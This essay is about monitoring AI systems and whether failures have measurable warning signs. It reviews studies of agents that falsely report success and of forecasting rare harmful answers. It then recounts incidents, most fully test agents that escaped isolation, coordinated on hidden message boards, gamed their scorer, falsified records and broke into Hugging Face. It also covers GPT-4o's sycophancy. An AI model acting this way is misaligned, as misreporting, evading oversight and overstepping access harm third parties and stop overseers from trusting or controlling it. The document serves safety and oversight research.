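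Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns did not help. In a similar test with another model, the average number of tasks solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though differences that small could be due to chance. The researchers then simulated better monitors and found that stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had measured scored 0.50 to 0.55.

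Those thresholds apply to stopping a run outright, which throws away the work done so far. An alert that only sends someone to look, as in a telephone exchange, might be worthwhile with a weaker monitor. Waiting longer before raising an alarm may also help. The FailFast–RestartSmart system holds back its alarms for the first 20 steps, and its developers report token savings of 15 to 20 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

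### Agents that announce success after failing

Even at the end of a run, the agent's own account may be wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs on tau2-Bench by eight families of models. In airline and retail tasks, the agent ended 45 to 48 percent of the failed runs by announcing success, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist in the database. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for a Qwen model trained to reason at length before acting. The Qwen model tended to reason that its action must have worked, without checking.

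In telecom tasks the share was only 3 percent. The simulated customer in these tasks can check the phone independently, which may discourage false reports. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain has this feature.

Advani also examined AppWorld, where agents use email, payment and music apps. Some agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. In 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. This figure excludes two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

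Monitors that read the agent's words have serious trouble detecting false reports of success. Advani asked five language models, with five different prompts, to distinguish these reports from real successes on tau2-Bench. None scored above an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification to check against. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the job was done. They were more likely to flag runs in which the agent had admitted failure, where the customer needs the monitor least. Such a judge is not an independent second check, because its main source of error is the same confident message the customer has read.

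Hiding the closing message helped only slightly. AppWorld runs have no closing message, and the judges still scored at most 0.54 there, apparently because they took a long series of tool calls as a sign of success.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-Bench tasks they had not seen. If an operator reviewed the 10 percent of runs with the highest scores, such a classifier would find 72 percent of the false reports, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. When Advani trained a classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Fifty to a hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to around 0.8.

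On AppWorld, a classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of tool calls. False reports typically came after the agent had read data many times without changing anything. But the test only compared false reports with admitted failures. It included no successful runs, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would find failures in normal use.

These classifiers also work on finished runs, so they give no early warning. An operator who controls the database can check more reliably by looking for the refund there.

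### Failing training runs

Monitors can also watch a model during training. The signals are mostly numbers, such as the model's average prediction error, so an agent's confident wording can't mislead the monitor. Prediction is still difficult. The best monitor in one comparison caught 41 percent of failing runs and raised one false alarm for every five healthy runs. PrefixGuard with a three-step horizon caught a larger share of failing runs on all four agent benchmarks, with fewer false alarms, but it caught most of them near the end of the run.

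## Rare harmful answers: estimating the rate before any is seen

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test results but no live runs to monitor yet. The model may have refused every one of thousands of test requests for dangerous help. But after release it may receive millions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could still happen daily.

### What a clean test rules out

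Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests, and the developer tests it on n independent requests of the kind it will later receive. The chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

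p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 3,000 tests produce no harmful answers, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to 1,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may well be zero, but these tests can't establish that. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need three million tests with no harmful answers.

Modest guarantees require far fewer test runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a more exact version of the same bound and calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 90 percent confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5 percent of the time. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with broader ones that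 also count gibberish or any failure to refuse.

### Measuring risk when every answer looks safe

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

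Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up across many answers, as they do when a judge checks an agent at every step. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the questions would be counted as having produced a harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their method on this hidden variation. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful, but two queries that both got a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred. Like a cloud chamber, the method measures something well before anyone could see it.

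Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. By the rule of three, if a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to one query, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead chose one fixed harmful sentence per topic and multiplied together the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and works however small the probability is, but it leaves out other wordings of the same information.

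### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The next step is to estimate how high the elicitation probability will be for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score ψ rises with p and can be any real number, so a straight line drawn through the scores never predicts a probability above 1.

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls as its training grows. That is a reason to try the assumption rather than a proof. With a Gumbel tail, each equal step up in score reduces the share of queries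 above it by the same factor, once the scores are high enough. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. To find the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints the formula with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting back to a probability gives p = e^(−e^(−Q)). Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

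In a made-up test of 1,000 queries, using only two points, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the tenth riskiest has 0.000001. If we treat these as the one-in-1,000 and one-in-100 levels, we get a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent.

| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | |
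| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

If the model answered each test query once, the chance of seeing any harmful answer would be about 1 in 6,000, so the test would almost certainly find none. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly 1 in 10, because many small probabilities add up.

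The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it relies on. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7 percent to 0.03 percent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each (the version before it was trained as an assistant). Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the measured value.

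In another experiment, on misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a business gives the model, varied across about 100,000 versions.

The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

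| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is a lot for a decision about releasing a model. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets helped. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900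 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because some test sets already included a system prompt that made the model prefer the misaligned option, which left less to forecast. When no prompt in the test set did this, the new method's error was 0.19 and the other method's was 0.28, a much smaller advantage for the new method.

The direction of an error matters too, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72 percent of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. The best method depended on the size of the penalty for underestimates.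 When the penalty was heavy, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues dropped the fixed sentence and sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, checking each for a telltale keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though over a shorter range of up to 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this 75 percent of the time.

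Angell and colleagues have since used importance sampling to estimate the rate from 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling needs. They adjust the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals.

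In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted similar techniques from physics. So far they have applied these techniques only to a tiny model that writes children's stories, for example to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues.

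### A standing risk and an impending failure

Suppose a forecast puts the rate at five harmful answers per million requests. In response, the developer could delay the release, train the model further or add a filter. But the forecast doesn't show which requests will produce harmful answers or when they will arrive, so it gives no lead time before any particular failure. It is like an insurer's estimate of how many buildings will burn next year, whereas a smoke detector responds to one wire that is overheating now.

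There may also be no incipient stage to detect. If a query has a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, nothing need go wrong before one appears. The model draws its tokens at random, and some draws happen to produce a harmful answer.

An operator could in principle measure the elicitation probability of each incoming query and hold back the risky ones, which would warn of a particular failure before it happened. However, this would take hundreds of sampled answers per query even with importance sampling, and checking the one answer the user is about to see takes much less computation. Jones and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would keep the estimate of the ongoing risk up to date, but it would not warn of a particular failure.

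### When deployment brings a new kind of query

All these calculations, including the rule of three, assume that deployment queries come from the same mix as the test queries. Jones and colleagues made sure of this by splitting a single collection at random, and did not study what happens when the mix changes.

Even with the same mix of requests, a small test can miss a rare kind. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of including none that use the trick, in which case its highest scores would all come from ordinary requests. At a million requests a day, about 100 would use the trick and about 50 would get harmful answers.

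In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that this type of forecast fails on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of prompts that users had written to chatbots, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by almost two orders of magnitude.

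Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. The difference may arise because one model wrote all their queries on a given topic from the same instructions, which probably made the queries much more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error tends to push this forecast up when the tail is straight. A rare kind of query missing from the test pushes it down, as does a tail that curves towards higher risk.

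One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, researchers trained it so that its riskiest queries fell close to the fitted line. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to reveal the password. The researchers acknowledge that training on a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer. They checked for this by sampling longer replies and found no leaks, but they tested only this artificial task.

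OpenAI has tested the assumption on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. They used the rate of bad replies as their forecast. To isolate the effect of changing requests, they compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from its predecessor's deployment with those in conversations from its own. Across 20 types of misbehaviour, the change in conversations altered the rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the simulation and the live service caused larger errors, and the worst forecast was 21 times too low.

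OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is good evidence that last month's requests resemble next month's closely enough to forecast fairly common failures. But it also states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost five times daily. A small change in the mix of requests has little effect on common failures, but it can introduce the one kind of request that causes a rare failure. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

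The assumption is even less likely to hold for attackers, because they change their requests until something works. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's elicitation probability was less than one in a million, but for the most effective rewording it was 19 percent. They also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries in this collection, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the deployment set also had a version in the test set. The test set may not contain any version of an attacker's next request.

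## Three AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: what could be seen beforehand

In most of the AI studies above, researchers chose the signal in advance and knew which cases had failed. People running a live AI service have neither advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three incidents in enough detail to reconstruct what their staff could have seen before they recognised the harm. People overruled some warning signs that tools had measured and noticed others that they had no way to measure. Systems recorded still others, but nobody read the records in time.

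### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

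OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good before the launch. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

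OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their unease was a precursor, because it came before any ordinary user had the update, but OpenAI had no scale for measuring it and no threshold at which it would stop a launch. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

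The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so a model that had learned to give agreeable answers would tend to do well on the test, much as oil mist can pass a generator's filter test.

OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Testing them one at a time could not show their combined effect, so evaluating the finished model was the main chance to catch the problem.

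OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or someone's judgement. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible, but the new rule sets no threshold, so somebody still has to decide how many uneasy testers are enough to block a launch. If one were always enough, OpenAI might release very few updates.

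### The faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's incident developed over weeks. On 5 August 2025, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the share at about 0.8 percent. Two more faults began in the last week of August. One put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the other made the system choose poor tokens too often. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Engineers rolled out fixes between 2 and 18 September.

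The early misrouting was a small-scale failure rather than a precursor to one, because it had already affected the users behind that first 0.8 percent. Still, anyone who had found it on the first day would have had 24 days to fix it before it became much worse.

Part of the reason the evaluations missed it, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task could still come out right after a bad step. The evaluations were also noisy, and a small drop is hard to see in a noisy score. Suppose a model normally answers a share p of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers that share by δ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an evaluator needs roughly

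n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

questions before the fault and as many again after it. Suppose also that p is 70 percent and that a misrouted question is 50 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. (Both figures are made up.)

| Share of requests misrouted | Drop in overall score | Questions needed before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 0.4 points | 210,000 each |
| 16% | 8 points | 525 each |

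Detecting a fault that is 20 times as common takes only one four-hundredth as many questions. An ordinary benchmark could have caught the fault at its peak but would almost certainly have missed it in early August. Even at the peak, the test questions would have had to pass through the same routing as users' requests. If an evaluator sends them straight to a healthy server, no number of questions will reveal the problem. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

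Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The way requests were routed made this harder. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A few people therefore got one bad answer after another while most saw nothing unusual, a pattern that looks much like a few dissatisfied customers from the outside.

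Once all three faults were active, they produced different symptoms on different systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as describing a confusing mix of reports that pointed to no single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open, so they often could not examine the answers users complained about. Anthropic began investigating in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults went unnoticed internally for too long.

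Complaints were the most useful signal in this incident, but Anthropic doesn't mention any threshold for them. CUSUM might have picked up the slow rise, but only if someone knew the normal number of complaints per thousand requests. Without that figure, staff can easily accept each week's slightly higher level as normal, which has the same effect as drift compensation in a smoke detector.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for tracing complaints to their causes, and it added a test for unexpected characters. These measures did not end the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company defended another postmortem, this one about quality problems in its coding agent, Claude Code.

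### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the agents' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Many of the tasks turned out to have no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

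The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking others for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service | Around this time, an internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
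| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service | Nobody that day |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find the intrusion and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt service | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
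| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |

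On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a tool with a working threshold raised an alert. Responders correctly identified the source and found that agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Perhaps the activity looked ordinary for a test whose purpose was hacking. Scanning a network is much less suspicious among agents told to find weaknesses than in an accounts department, just as smoke is less suspicious where someone is welding.

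The response to the outage on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. The repairs did not change what had led the agents to misuse the service, and the agents had a new message board the day after testing resumed.

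### What the agents' messages showed

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

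An agent with an unsolvable task started the main message board at about 23:00 on 8 July, Universal Time. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At first they mostly asked for help and worked together on solutions. By 10 July, most of the messages were about deceiving the program that scored the test. That morning, an agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face, and others spent the day trying to access private data there. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July.

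The board gave about 54 hours of warning before that moment, and the posted credentials gave 19. Either would have been long enough for a person to stop the test. The messages were full of abbreviations, but their purpose was not well hidden, and many agents wrote in their private reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours beforehand.

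OpenAI had recorded all this, but nobody read it in time. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company did not know the attack was happening. A separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face. METR's investigators had no mandate to examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of who noticed what comes from OpenAI alone.

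Even afterwards, reading the records properly took Wijk and colleagues six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes took a while to catch. At least 96 of the records also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

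These agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, so the normal number of messages between them was zero. As with the clean hydrogen inside a generator, almost any reading above the background would have been worth checking, so a useful alarm would not have required anyone to understand 70,000 messages.

OpenAI found more evidence when it reviewed the training records. The main model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during one of its training runs. The rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during a training run. Both trends came before the break-in, but OpenAI measured them only in its investigation.

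*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a September 2026 *New York Times* report. Two employees had emailed executives to say they were worried about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The emails concerned the lack of a detector rather than anything a detector had picked up, so they weren't a precursor in the sense used here.

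### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also drawing up severity levels that define which behaviour staff must escalate. The team that saw the messages in May apparently had no such rule, and OpenAI doesn't report what the team did next.

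OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded it after studying this one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and a 1 percent false-alarm rate across 20,000 healthy runs would produce 200 alarms. If staff spent the full 30 minutes on each, they would need 100 hours, and alarm fatigue would be a serious risk. OpenAI reserves pages for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the number, but it hasn't reported by how much.

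### Judging the signs without knowing the outcome

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI describes this more mildly, but agrees that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Both are writing with hindsight. Judging the people involved fairly, or judging how useful a sign will be for the next incident, also requires knowing how often the same sign appears without an incident following.

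The testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o in April 2025, but one correct warning doesn't show how often they would also be uneasy about a good update. Suppose one update in 20 is bad enough to withdraw, and testers say that 80 percent of the bad ones feel off. If they also say this about 10 percent of the good ones, an update that feels off has a 30 percent chance of being bad, and delaying it is probably wise. If they say it about half of the good ones, the chance is only 8 percent.

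For most of the signs in these incidents, nobody has published the figures needed.

| Sign | What people did with it | How often it appears when nothing follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers' feeling that GPT-4o was off | Noticed it but had no measure | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't reported what testers said about earlier updates |
| Early complaints about Claude | Noticed them but had no measure | Often, since some users always complain, but the normal rate is unpublished |
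| Agents' messages and internet access seen in May | Noticed them but had no measure | Unknown |
| Security alert of 27 June | Measured it and overruled it | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't reported how many alerts its hacking tests cause |
| Outage of 4 July | Measured it and repaired the service | Unknown, though outages have many ordinary causes |
| Agents' messages in July | Recorded them but did not read them in time | At least sometimes, since agents had used such boards since May with no known break-in on this scale |
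| Worsening behaviour in training | Recorded it but did not measure it in time | Unknown for training runs that led to no incident |

Hindsight can make message boards look like a more reliable warning sign than they are. In July, nearly every agent that had spent a few hours on the board joined the attack. But researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been creating unauthorised boards of several kinds since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too. Most of those boards may have led to nothing worse than cheating on a test. If so, shutting down every test in which a board appears might not be justified, but an alert that sends someone to look would be, because checking a board takes much less time than recovering from a break-in.

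Unsolvable tasks are the one sign for which a rough estimate is possible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Despite this strong association, an unsolved task is not a good predictor of what a particular agent will do. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over at least 20,000 agents, at least 4,400 or so had an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those with an unsolved task did not. The sign is more useful for deciding which runs to watch closely or which tasks to remove from the test.

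The choice of incidents adds to the problem. These three are well documented because they went wrong, and a company has little reason to write a postmortem about an update that felt off to testers but turned out fine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones. METR has also documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies. Such a log would show how often agents misbehave, but not how often a given sign is a false alarm. To measure that, companies would also have to record testers' doubts and security alerts before anyone knew the outcome, including doubts about updates that later succeeded and alerts that staff rightly dismissed.

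## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In five of the six cases, something measurable changed before at least some of the failures. The exception is rare harmful answers, where a developer can measure the overall risk but may find no sign that a particular answer is about to go wrong.

| Case | Is there a stage before the failure? | What can a monitor measure? | Does it stand out from the background? | Is it early enough to act on? |
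| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone exchanges | Yes, in a slow electrical burn | Thin smoke | Yes, except during smog or dusty work | Probably, but counts of fires caught are lacking |
| Hydrogen-cooled generators | Yes for overheating, hardly for cracks | Particles in the gas | Yes in clean gas, poorly in oil mist | Often by minutes, sometimes by days |
| Repetition loops | Probably, on two of three models | Activations | Partly, though text length may explain some of it | Yes for a program, no for a person |
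| Agents on long tasks | In some runs | The log of steps | Mainly in the last few steps | Sometimes, by a few steps |
| Rare harmful answers | Possibly not | The chance of a harmful answer | Only as a risk across many requests | No |
| Incidents of 2025 and 2026 | Yes, in hindsight | Complaints, security alerts, agents' messages | Mostly unknown | Yes, but staff did not act in time |

Most of the problems appear in the last two columns. A generator full of hydrogen and a group of AI agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other both had an almost perfectly clean background, so nearly any reading above normal was worth checking. Yet generator crews ignored alarms for years, and nobody at OpenAI read the agents' messages in time. The air in a telephone exchange is much dirtier, but a low alert threshold is tolerable there because checking an alert takes only a short walk. False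 alarms about loops are also tolerable if the only response is to generate the answer again.

The warning signs also differ in how closely they are tied to the fault. Pyrolysis particles come off the overheated part itself. An AI monitor's score may track something that only tends to accompany failure, such as a hard task or a long response. The same monitor can then do well in testing and badly in use.

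### A working test for a precursor

A sign has to meet five conditions before an operator can rely on it as a measurable precursor:

1. Someone has defined the failure and its onset without reference to the sign.
2. Records made at the time show the sign before the onset.
3. The operator knows how often the same sign appears in healthy operation.
4. The lead time is longer than the response takes.
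5. The monitor also works on cases that its designers did not use to build it or set its threshold.

To check the fourth condition, the operator needs to know the share of failures whose lead time exceeds the response time, counting missed failures as having no lead time. An average lead time isn't enough. If one alarm comes 2 minutes before a failure and another comes 58 minutes before, the average is 30 minutes, but a technician who needs 20 minutes will be too late for the first failure.

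Loops on the Apertus model come closest to passing, but the probe gave less warning on unfamiliar kinds of prompts and may have partly measured length.

The message board that preceded the Hugging Face break-in gave much earlier warning, but it is unknown how often such boards appear when a system is working normally. OpenAI extended its monitor only after studying that incident.

Smoke detection in telephone exchanges has a well-established background and a quick response, but its published record lacks counts of fires caught and missed. That is a thinner record than one would expect for some respected fire detectors. The physics partly makes up for this, because there is good reason to expect overheated PVC wires to give off similar particles each time.

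An alarm that fails this test can still be useful, as a slightly late loop alarm is, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to prevent a failure.

### Could one sign warn of any failure?

Smoke detectors work because engineers know what overheated insulation gives off. Nobody has comparable knowledge of most AI failures, so a warning sign that didn't require knowing the mechanism would be very useful. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Marten Scheffer and colleagues popularised the idea in a 2009 paper in *Nature*.

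Let x be the distance of some reading from its normal value, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the system has settled down, the variance V of x is the same at every step. Each step multiplies the old variance by a² and adds 1, so V = a²V + 1, which gives

V = 1 / (1 − a²)

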